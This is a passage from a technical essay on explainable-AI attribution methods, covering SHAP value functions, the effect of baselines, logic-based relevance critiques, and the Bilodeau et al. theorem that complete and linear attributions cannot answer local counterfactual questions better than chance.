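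This doesn't contradict the proof that the Shapley value satisfies the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the proof covers players who add nothing to the game $v$, which is a different function from the model $f$. In the conditional game, $x_2$ is a dummy feature of $f$ but not a dummy player, because it adds 1 to $v$ when it comes first. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a similar example with binary features, where the unused copy gets ¼ at the input (1, 1).

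The effect also appears with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements, and the trained model used only three. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. An auditor who saw a non-zero score for a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model was using it.

Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is $100x + y$ and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional score of $y$ drops from about +16 to −8. The score drops because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$ in this data, which makes $y = 0$ a sign of a high output.

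Estimating the conditional function causes another problem. If no past applicant had exactly this income or exactly this length of history, either value identifies the applicant, so knowing either one determines the prediction. The feature added first gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders splits it equally. Under the bank's additive rule, with an average score of 60, the applicant who scored 54 would get attributions of (−3, −3) instead of (+10, −16). Analysts can avoid this by including past applicants with similar values, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that.

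They also claim that conditional SHAP violates linearity, but this is less convincing. Their example compares the scores for the sum of two models with the scores each model gets when its own single feature is the only player. If both features are players in every case, the conditional averages add up, and so do the scores.

### Inputs that never occur

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional function on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations among the real-world features they represent. To find the effect of one input, they argue, we should set it to a chosen value and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which gives the interventional average. On this view, Lundberg and Lee chose the wrong definition, but the software that approximated it used the right average.

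To support the argument, Janzing and colleagues ran experiments on linear models, in which conditional scores had larger errors. They defined the correct score as the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean. Interventional SHAP gives exactly this score for a linear model, so the comparison is circular and adds no support to the causal argument.

The opposing complaint is that the interventional function evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. In the copied-feature example, it may evaluate the model at (−1, 1), although the two features are always equal. For a bank's model, it might combine one applicant's age of 20 with another's 30 years of credit history. Models aren't trained to give sensible outputs on such inputs. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, note that Slack and colleagues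 exploited this in 2020 to make an unfair model look fair. Such a model can discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that determine most of its scores.

Comparing $x_1$ with two other models, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, helps settle the disagreement. All three give the same output for every input that occurs. Interventional SHAP gives them scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), while conditional SHAP gives (½, ½) each time. If an auditor wants to know which column the model reads, the interventional scores are the better guide, although computing them requires evaluating the model on inputs that never occur. If the auditor wants to know how much each column reveals about the prediction, the conditional scores make sense, including the credit they give to an unused copy.

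### How the baseline changes the scores

Integrated Gradients needs no value function, but it does need a baseline. Sarpong and Commey list common choices, including a vector of zeros, the average input, random training examples, a blurred image and a paraphrased sentence. Under the bank's multiplicative rule, the applicant with an income of 60 and 2 years of history always scores 12, but the attributions vary:

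| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Years of history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical applicant (40, 10) | 40 | +12 | −40 |
| Richer applicant (80, 5) | 40 | −7 | −21 |
| All zeros (0, 0) | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Same history, lower income (40, 2) | 8 | +4 | 0 |

Each row correctly divides the score difference for a different comparison. The typical and the richer applicant have the same score, so the total is −28 both times, yet income's attribution changes sign. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this flexibility as useful. They suggest that a baseline matching the features a rejected applicant can't change, as in the last row, may serve that applicant better. They admit that choosing and interpreting a baseline is an extra burden on the user.

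The meaning of a zero baseline can also depend on how the data is stored. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by adding a constant to every input of a network and adjusting the first layer to cancel it. The two networks have the same outputs and gradients for every image.

The bank can run the same test. Suppose it stores income as the amount above 50, so the applicant's 60 becomes 10, and rewrites the formula so that every applicant keeps the same score. With the original data, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives (+6, +6). After the change, zero stands for an income of 50, and the same method and baseline give (+1, +11). The attributions add up to 12 in both cases, so checking completeness would not reveal the problem.

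Kindermans and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients failed their test when the baseline was a vector of zeros and passed when it was a black image. They had shifted the pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], so zero represented white instead of black, while the black image shifted with the data and stayed black. If the bank also shifts its baseline with the data, the attributions return to (+6, +6), as affine scale invariance requires. The test doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the two networks take different inputs. It shows that a baseline should correspond to something in the world, such as a black image or a typical applicant.

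### Zero for a feature that matters

The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the model does not use, but a feature the model does use can also score zero.

A feature can get a zero score because its value matches the baseline. In the last row of the table, history gets zero because the baseline also has 2 years, although each further year would add 6 points. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives zero to every black pixel, even if the model recognises an animal by its black stripes.

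Another way is cancellation. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it is −½ if $x_2 = 0$ and 1½ if $x_2 = 1$. At the input (1, 1), the order of learning the features matters:

- If $x_1$ comes first, the expected output rises from ¾ to 1, and learning $x_2$ then changes nothing.
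- If $x_2$ comes first, the expected output rises from ¾ to 1¼, and learning $x_1$ then lowers it to 1.

The contributions of $x_1$ are +¼ and −¼, so its score is 0, while the score of $x_2$ is ¼. Yet changing $x_1$ would raise the output to 1½, and changing $x_2$ would leave it unchanged. Interventional and conditional SHAP both give these scores because the features are independent. Létoffé and colleagues found the same pattern in a continuous model, so it doesn't depend on the features being binary.

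### Relevance in logic

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang used examples like this one to argue more broadly against SHAP. They judge its scores against a logic-based definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and otherwise irrelevant. Changing an irrelevant feature by itself can never change the prediction.

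*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses as its main example a function of four yes-or-no features, which can be read as an alarm with a switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds (output 1) if the switch is on and exactly one sensor is triggered. Currently, the switch is on but no sensor is triggered, so the alarm is silent.

The only minimal sufficient set consists of the three sensors. While they are all quiet the alarm stays silent whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. Its SHAP score comes from the following averages, with all 16 combinations equally likely:

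| Sensors already known to be quiet | Expected output, switch unknown | Expected output, switch on | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| one | ¼ | ½ | +¼ |
| two | ¼ | ½ | +¼ |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of ¼, so the switch scores 11/64, or about 0.17. Each sensor gets about −0.12, so the irrelevant switch has the largest absolute score.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, computing the exact scores at each of the 16 inputs. They counted how many functions went wrong for at least one input:

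| Disagreement with logical relevance | Share of functions |
|---|---:|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% |

The problem is rarer among individual predictions than these shares suggest, because a function counts if just one of its 16 inputs shows the disagreement. The alarm's problem, in the last row, arises in 1,664 of about 1.05 million combinations of function and input, or 0.16%. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with this problem also exist for every number of features above four.

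Their 2024 revision, *Explainability is Not a Game*, describes a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students it predicts 0, except that arts students get 4 if they come from a rural home and 7 if they come from an urban one. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, honours status alone guarantees the prediction, but it scores 0, while the urban home scores 0.08 and the field of study −0.5. If the predictions of 4 and 7 become 2 and 3, honours status gets the highest score, 0.28, although the predictions for honours students have not changed.

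### Replies and a modified score

An obvious reply is that logical relevance and SHAP measure different things. Before the dispute, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treated Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as equally valid kinds of explanation. Shapley values average over other inputs, while minimal sufficient sets concern the prediction in isolation. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answer that this difference doesn't justify giving a score of zero to a crucial feature and the largest score to one that plays no role in any explanation. They add that SHAP's advocates had promised more. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to predictions in 2010, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero.

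The reply seems right about the mathematics. The alarm's switch isn't a dummy feature, because when one sensor is triggered, the switch determines whether the alarm sounds. Having it on makes the alarm more likely than average to sound, so its positive score is correct, and the counterexamples don't contradict any Shapley axiom. But Huang and Marques-Silva are right that an engineer who wants to know why the alarm is silent will be misled by starting with the highest-scoring feature.

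Logical relevance also has limits. If a model computes $x_1$ OR $x_2$ and both are 1, both features are relevant because either is sufficient for an output of 1, but changing just one of them has no effect on the output.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the group extends the criticism to single baselines. The alarm example supports this criticism, because a baseline with the switch off and one sensor triggered gives the switch a score of +½ and that sensor −½.

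Their replacement sets $v(S) = 1$ if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction, and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel each other. A feature therefore scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The alarm's switch now gets 0 and each sensor gets ⅓. In the student example, honours status gets 1 and the other features get 0.

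This modification fixes the meaning of a zero score but has drawbacks. The scores always sum to 1, so they no longer divide the model's output or show whether a feature raised or lowered it. For numerical outputs, someone must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction. The modified scores at (1, 1) are again (½, ½) for AND, OR and the average of two features.

Checking sufficiency is also hard for complex models. The group's software, nuSHAP, can check it against a sample of inputs instead of all possible ones. If the sample is the training data and no other case shares any of the applicant's exact values, each feature looks sufficient on its own, so all features get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same weakness in conditional SHAP.

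Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, measuring their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better, since it uses their own score as the standard.

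### When a small score justifies dropping a feature

Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. This can discard a feature that the function depends on, because contributions can cancel at every point in a dataset as well as at a single point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this with data lying on a ring and a function that depends on both coordinates. They chose the function's values off the ring so that one coordinate's interventional SHAP score is zero everywhere on the ring.

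A smaller example works the same way. Let the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) be equally common, and let no others occur:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Occurs in the data | Output | Interventional SHAP score of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | no | 2 | 4/3 |
| (1, 1) | no | −3 | −5/3 |
| (2, 0) | no | 0 | −1/3 |

The average absolute score of $x_1$ over the data is exactly zero. But the first two inputs differ only in $x_1$ and have different outputs, so $x_2$ alone does not determine the model's predictions. The score is zero despite this dependence because of the model's outputs of 2 and −3 for inputs that never occur.

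The last three rows suggest the remedy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support, which for a data table like this one contains every combination of the features' individual values. They prove that a feature's interventional SHAP score is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's output there doesn't depend on that feature.

The proof splits the Shapley formula for feature $i$ into two weighted averages of the value function, so that the score is $A_i f - B_i f$. Feature $i$ is always known in $A_i f$ and always missing in $B_i f$, so $B_i f$ can't depend on it. If the score is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$ and can't depend on feature $i$ either. The difficult step is to show that $A_i$ is invertible, meaning that different functions $f$ always give different $A_i f$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this with Lie algebra, the mathematics of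 operations whose order matters. It follows that $f$ itself doesn't depend on feature $i$.

An approximate version of the result also holds, which matters because scores in practice are small rather than zero. Suppose the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the scores are both computed and averaged over the extended distribution, in which the features vary independently. If a feature's average absolute score is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$.

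A function that always returns ½ has a squared error of at most ¼, so the theorem is informative only when its bound, $d^2\varepsilon$, is below ¼. This requires an average score below 0.0025 with ten features and below 0.000025 with a hundred.

The error is also an average over the extended distribution. If realistic inputs make up only 1% of it, a mean squared error of 0.01 is compatible with being completely wrong on every realistic input. An exact zero throughout the extended support doesn't have this problem.

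To apply the procedure, the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, which breaks the links between features, then runs Kernel SHAP on the shuffled table and averages each feature's absolute scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for Kernel SHAP, with an added term for sampling error. The bound holds even if Kernel SHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly. They offer the procedure to the many people who already discard features based on their SHAP scores, but don't recommend it as a first choice for selecting features, because better methods exist.

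## Why complete attributions cannot answer local counterfactual questions

SHAP scores averaged over enough inputs can show that a model ignores a feature, but a loan applicant who wants to know how a raise would affect the model's decision has scores for only one input. Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024) proved that scores from SHAP or Integrated Gradients may then be no better than a coin toss for answering the applicant's question. The proof is short and can be followed using models with a single feature.

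### Deciding from the scores alone

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. The user knows the input $x$, the baseline and the attribution method, and sees the attribution, but doesn't run the model. The user chooses between two hypotheses about how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value. For the applicant, the null hypothesis could be that the output falls as income rises across this range, and the alternative that it rises. Many models fit neither hypothesis, and excluding them from the test makes the user's task easier.

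A test is any rule $h$ that takes the attribution vector $\Phi(f)$ of a model $f$ and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. For example, "reject if income's score is positive" is a rule that always returns 0 or 1. A rule may use all the scores and process them in any way, such as ranking them or feeding them to a second network trained to interpret them. The theorem therefore applies to anything a user could compute from the scores.

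Two rates measure how good a test is. The true positive rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, and the true negative rate is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true. Both depend on which model the user happens to face, so the theorem uses the worst case:

$$\text{TPR} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)) \qquad\qquad \text{TNR} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big]$$

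Here $\mathcal{F}_0$ is the set of possible models for which the null hypothesis holds, $\mathcal{F}_1$ is the set for which the alternative holds, and "inf" means the lowest value over the set.

A perfect test has both rates equal to 1. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $q$ every time has a true positive rate of $q$ and a true negative rate of $1 - q$. These always sum to 1, which is what random guessing means in the theorem. A fixed rule can do worse, because both of its rates are zero if it misjudges just one model of each kind.

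### Two properties and two assumptions

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning: the scores sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline distribution. "Linear" has a special meaning. It concerns only models that are sums of one-feature functions,

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

and it requires feature $j$ to get the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Together with completeness, this leaves no choice about the scores of such models:

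$$\Phi_j(f) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

where $X_j$ is the feature's value in a random baseline.

Ordinary linearity combined with dummy and completeness leads to the same formula, so the theorem covers every method that satisfies all five axioms from 2017.

The theorem also covers some methods without a general proof of linearity, such as Guided Integrated Gradients. When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, every path from baseline to input gives the same scores, which is enough for the theorem to apply. Conditional SHAP is linear in the ordinary sense, but it does not meet the theorem's definition when features are dependent, because it can then give a nonzero score to a feature the model does not use.

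Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix that Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties. SHAP has them for the same reason that it can recover the curves of a generalized additive model. Integrated Gradients has them because, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the gradient for feature $j$ depends only on $x_j$, so the other features don't affect its integral.

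The first assumption is that the baseline distribution puts some probability outside the neighbourhood from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. People choose baselines such as a black image or a typical applicant because they differ from the input, so most baselines meet this assumption. If the baseline lay inside the neighbourhood, the score of a one-feature model would answer a local counterfactual question, because it would be the difference between the current output and the output at a nearby value.

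The second assumption is that, for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, the model class contains simple models that behave in those ways near the input and continue outside the neighbourhood in a few straight pieces. ReLU networks satisfy this assumption, but linear models don't, because each has the same slope everywhere. If a user knows that a model is linear, they can work out from a score of 2 for a feature 3 below its baseline that the slope is −⅔.

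Under these assumptions, for every complete and linear method and every test,

$$\text{TNR} \le 1 - \text{TPR}$$

Flipping a coin already meets the theorem's bound, so no test based on the scores can guarantee better results than a coin flip. The scores in the theorem are exact, so drawing more samples or taking more steps along the path would not help.

### Three models that show why

Take a model with one feature, an input of 0, a single baseline of 3 and a neighbourhood of [−1, 1]. Consider three possible models:

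$$A(x) = x - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

$$B(x) = -x + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

$$C(x) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The ReLU term is zero up to $x = 1$, so within the neighbourhood $A$ and $C$ equal $x$ and $B$ equals $-x$. Beyond 1, the ReLU term changes the slope of each function. At $x = 3$, $A$ and $B$ both equal −2, while $C$ equals 5.

All three models output 0 at the input. By completeness, the feature's score is the output at 0 minus the output at 3. The table divides this difference into the part that arises between 3 and 1, outside the neighbourhood, and the part that arises between 1 and 0, inside it:

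| Model | Near the input | Output at 3 | Change from 3 to 1 | Change from 1 to 0 | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $A$ | rises with $x$ | −2 | +3 | −1 | 2 |
| $B$ | falls with $x$ | −2 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| $C$ | rises with $x$ | 5 | −4 | −1 | −5 |

The user wants to know the change inside the neighbourhood but sees only the total. Integrated Gradients gets the same totals by adding up gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, most of which lies outside the neighbourhood. For $A$, the gradient is 1 over one third of the line and −1.5 over the other two thirds, which averages −⅔. Multiplying by the feature's change of −3 gives 2.

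Suppose a test decides "rises" with probability $q$ when the score is 2. $A$ rises and scores 2, so the true positive rate can't exceed $q$. $B$ also scores 2 but falls, so the true negative rate can't exceed $1 - q$. The two rates therefore sum to at most 1, whatever the test does with other scores, which proves the theorem for the example.

The reverse inference also fails. $C$ is identical to $A$ throughout the neighbourhood, yet its score is −5, so an applicant couldn't work out the attribution just by knowing exactly how the model behaves nearby.

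In the worst case, the natural rules do worse than a coin flip. If the user takes a positive score to mean that the output rises, the rule is wrong on $B$ and $C$, so both rates are zero. A user who notices that the input is below the baseline might instead take a positive score to mean that the output falls. This rule is wrong on $A$ and on $-x + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which falls near the input but has a score of −5.

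Nor is a large score any safer than a small one. For any number $s$, the two models

$$x - \frac{s+3}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -x + \frac{3-s}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

both score $s$, though one rises and the other falls near the input. For a score of 1,000, the coefficients on the ReLU are −501.5 and −498.5. As Bilodeau and colleagues put it in their summary of the proof, for every model a test gets right there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong.

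### The general proof

The general argument uses the same trick of leaving the model alone near the input and bending it elsewhere. Let $g$ be any behaviour the user might want to detect, written as a function of feature $j$, and let $r(t)$ be the distance by which $t$ lies outside the neighbourhood, so that $r$ is zero inside it. Now consider the model

$$f(x) = g(x_j) + c\,r(x_j)$$

The added term has no effect near the input, but it changes the average output over the baselines by $c\,\mathbb{E}[r(X_j)]$. The first assumption makes this expectation positive. We can therefore give the feature any score $s$ by choosing

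$$c = \frac{g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g(X_j)] - s}{\mathbb{E}[r(X_j)]}$$

If we do this for a behaviour from each hypothesis, with the same $s$, we get two models with identical attributions. The second assumption ensures that both models are possible, so the argument about $q$ applies.

For example, suppose the baselines are spread evenly from −3 to 3. One third of them lie inside the neighbourhood, and the average of $r$ is ⅔. The feature then gets a score of 2 only if $c$ is −3, whether the model equals $x$ or $-x$ near the input.

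The formula also covers the case where hardly any baselines are outside the neighbourhood. If 99 baselines in 100 equal 0 and one equals 3, model $A$ has to drop to −200 rather than −2 at 3 to get a score of 2. The theorem still holds, but it relies on a model that changes very steeply away from the input.

With more features, we can choose a local behaviour and a score for each one separately and add the resulting functions together. Every list of scores is therefore compatible with every combination of local behaviours of this additive kind, so comparing features doesn't help. With an input of (0, 0) and a baseline of (3, 3), the model

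$$10x_1 - 15.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 0.1x_2 - 50.15\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

gets the attribution (1, 100). Anyone ranking the features would put $x_2$ far ahead, although near the input a change in $x_1$ has a hundred times the effect of an equal change in $x_2$.

Knowing the prediction as well doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ both output 0 at the input, and their outputs at the baseline are also equal.

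Giving up completeness is not enough to solve the problem. Occlusion isn't complete when features interact, but for a one-feature model it returns the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, as a complete method does, so it gives both $A$ and $B$ a score of 2. The same argument applies to any method that scores one-feature models this way, however it scores models with more features.

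### What follows for recourse

The first corollary concerns recourse, which Bilodeau and colleagues treat as the task of telling whether a model increases or decreases in feature $j$ near the input. One of models $A$ and $B$ increases and the other decreases, so no test based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing.

Under the bank's multiplicative rule, the applicant's attribution was (+12, −40) against a baseline income of 40 and 10 years of history. Two quite different models would give the same numbers. In both, each year of history adds 5 points, and 8 missing years cost 40. They differ in how they treat income:

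| | Points per unit of income up to 50 | Points per unit of income above 50 | Attribution | Effect of a raise from 60 to 70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First model | 1 | 0.2 | (+12, −40) | +2 |
| Second model | 1.4 | −0.2 | (+12, −40) | −2 |

For incomes within 10 of the applicant's, raising income always increases the first model's output and always decreases the second's. The attribution for income is +12 in both models because each model's output rises by 12 points between incomes of 40 and 60, mostly below 50.

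The second model may look implausible, since banks rarely penalize applicants for a higher income. An applicant who can rule it out for that reason knows that a raise would help, but this knowledge comes from an assumption about banks. The applicant could have reached the same conclusion without seeing the attribution.

### What follows for spurious features

The second corollary concerns spurious features, such as the watermark on a hospital's X-rays. Bilodeau and colleagues summarize the task as deciding whether, near the input, the model is constant in feature $j$ or varies significantly with it.

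The formal definition in Bilodeau and colleagues' appendix instead compares two hypotheses about the output's level. Under one, the output stays at or below 0 throughout the neighbourhood, and under the other it reaches some positive level $\varepsilon$. Their proof compares a model that is constant at 0 there with one that is constant at $\varepsilon$. Neither model responds to the feature near the input, so this pair shows only that the output's level can't be inferred from the attribution, and the hospital already knows that level from the prediction.

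Fortunately, the hospital's actual question needs only a different pair of models. Let $x$ be the brightness of the watermark, with the same input, baseline and neighbourhood as before, and consider

$$D(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

This model is flat across the neighbourhood and drops to −2 at the baseline, so it scores 2. Model $A$ also scores 2, although its output changes by 2 across the neighbourhood. No test based on this score can reliably tell the two models apart, so the corollary holds for the question as people would normally understand it.

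A score of zero is no more reliable. The model $x - 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ equals $x$ near the input, so small changes to $x$ change its output, but its score is zero because it returns to 0 at the baseline. The hospital could therefore see a score of 2 for a watermark that doesn't affect the estimate for any similar film, and a score of 0 for one that does shift the estimate. Neither result violates the dummy axiom, because both models depend on the watermark somewhere. Similarly, a Shapley value near zero in the clinical trials doesn't show that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

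These models were constructed to prove the theorem, which doesn't show how often trained networks resemble them. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report results close to random guessing for networks trained on real data.

### Where the gradient does better

The plain gradient at the input is 1 for $A$, −1 for $B$ and 1 for $C$. It gives the same value to $A$ and $C$, which behave alike near the input, and a different value to $B$, which behaves differently there. It can do this because it isn't complete. Changing the model outside the neighbourhood of the input doesn't affect the gradient.

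Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed at these tasks when the changes are small enough. By the definition of a derivative, if the slope at the input is positive, a sufficiently small increase in the feature raises the output. For the loan applicant, multiplying the gradient of 0.2 points per unit of income by a raise of 10 gives the correct gain of 2 points, because the multiplicative rule is linear in income when the history is fixed.

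The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the proof chooses $\delta$ after fixing the model. Most users have to do it the other way round. The applicant has been offered a raise of a certain size, and doesn't know whether it is small enough for this particular model. If $\delta$ stays at 1 for all models, the gradient can fail too:

- $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and a model that always outputs 0 both have a gradient of 0 at the input, but the first rises by ½ inside the neighbourhood. A hospital using the gradient to look for spurious features couldn't tell them apart.
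- $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.01)$ has a gradient of 1 at the input, but it turns round almost at once and has fallen to −0.98 by $x = 1$.

A limit on curvature would solve this. If the second derivative for the feature never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, then the gradient's prediction for a change of size $t$ is wrong by at most $Mt^2/2$. The predicted direction is right whenever $t$ is less than twice the absolute gradient divided by $M$. But the user needs to know $M$, which cannot be determined from the gradient or the prediction, and a ReLU network has no such limit at its kinks.

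Decision trees and random forests are a more extreme case. Their outputs are constant within small regions and jump between them, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists. A zero gradient is correct for a small enough raise, which leaves the score unchanged. But the gradient is zero for every such model, so the applicant cannot learn from it how a raise of 10 would affect the score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses the gradients of piecewise constant functions as an example of a non-trivial but uninformative explanation.

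The contrast with the gradient resembles the conflict Samet and Tauman found between two kinds of price. Their result concerns only the sign of a price, while the impossibility theorem covers any decision based on the scores.

### Completeness and linearity can coexist

Some papers from 2026 misreport the theorem. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), which proves a separate result about ranking correlated features, credits Bilodeau and colleagues with a proof that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". But SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, whichever meaning of "linear" one uses. If no method had both, the theorem would be true but pointless, because it would apply to no methods.

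Completeness conflicts with some other properties, such as the local dummy axiom that Taimeskhanov and Garreau considered, but that conflict does not depend on linearity.

Sarpong and Commey give a looser version, in which no method can combine linearity, completeness and "a faithfulness-style criterion". This is a fair paraphrase if the criterion is to answer local counterfactual questions better than chance, and if the theorem's two assumptions hold. Their table of axioms correctly lists both completeness and linearity as properties of the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. But they also conclude that disagreement between attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, which doesn't follow. Models $A$, $B$ and $C$ each have only one feature to credit, so all complete methods must agree on 2, 2 and −5, and none can distinguish $A$ from $B$. A match between SHAP and Integrated Gradients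 therefore doesn't help a user tell which of these two models is in use.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) correctly states the theorem that methods which are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing about local counterfactual behaviour. The paper's own method scores the internal components of a language model. For every possible number of components, it learns which ones to keep so that the model still behaves the same way when the others take the values they would have for a different input. The paper gives two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to this method.

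Arora and colleagues' first reason is that the method learns only an ordering. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ordering unchanged, so completeness doesn't constrain the scores. This is true, but it doesn't show that the scores are more informative. They also prove that, in expectation, a single step of training by simple gradient descent produces scores equivalent to centred Integrated Gradients, meaning Integrated Gradients with a common amount subtracted from every score. Centred scores aren't complete, but anyone with the original scores can calculate them, so the theorem, which covers every test that starts from the original scores, also covers tests that use the centred ones.

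The second reason, which they consider much more substantive, is that the method directly optimizes a loss function the user specifies, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. This is the better argument because, as training continues, the scores come to depend on how the model performs when various sets of components are replaced. If the loss measures what the user wants to know, running the model with those replacements can supply evidence that a single vector of Integrated Gradients scores lacks.

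## How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in a class. A bank, for example, uses one model, which may look nothing like $A$ or $B$. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often real models resemble the ones in the proof, and on whether people need local answers from these methods.

### Typical models and contrived ones

Critics of worst-case theorems usually object that the examples are contrived. Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute the negative result to very general assumptions about the model, which suggests that it might not hold for the models people actually train.

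Bilodeau and colleagues reply with a calculation about average cases. They consider one-feature models of the form

$$f(x) = a x^n - x$$

where $a$ comes from a normal distribution, and show that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time.

The calculation is short for an input of 1, a standard normal $a$ and $n$ of at least 2. The slope at the input is $na - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/n$. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score. If the baselines average zero and $m$ is the average of $X^n$ over them, the score is $a(1-m) - 1$. For $m$ below 1, this is positive when $a > 1/(1-m)$. The signs disagree when $a$ falls between the two thresholds, which has probability

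$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If $m$ is at least ½, the first threshold is at least 2, so the probability is at least $\Phi(2) - \Phi(½) \approx 0.286$. It is always below ½.

The proof needs the baselines to average zero, a condition missing from the proposition itself, and without it the result can fail badly:

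| Baselines | Signs disagree, $n = 2$ | Signs disagree, $n = 10$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| −0.9 or 0.9, equally likely | 31% | 40% |
| 0 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 2% |
| None: always answer "falls" | 31% | 46% |

A single baseline of 0.9 is close to the input, so the score mostly reflects the slope there. With baselines of −0.9 and 0.9 and $n = 2$, the score is negative unless $a$ exceeds 5.26, which almost never happens. A user who relies on its sign is therefore wrong as often as one who always answers "falls".

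The average-case result is also narrower than the theorem because it concerns only people who read the sign of the score, while the theorem covers every possible rule. Someone who knew that the model belonged to this family could solve for $a$ from the score and find the slope exactly. But users rarely know anything so specific about a neural network, and most of them read the sign.

Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to unusual functions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves negative results for several common classes of model, such as decision trees of unlimited depth. It also cites work showing that a developer can build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. A rejected applicant has good reason to care about the worst case if the bank supplies both the model and the explanation.

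### Experiments on small networks

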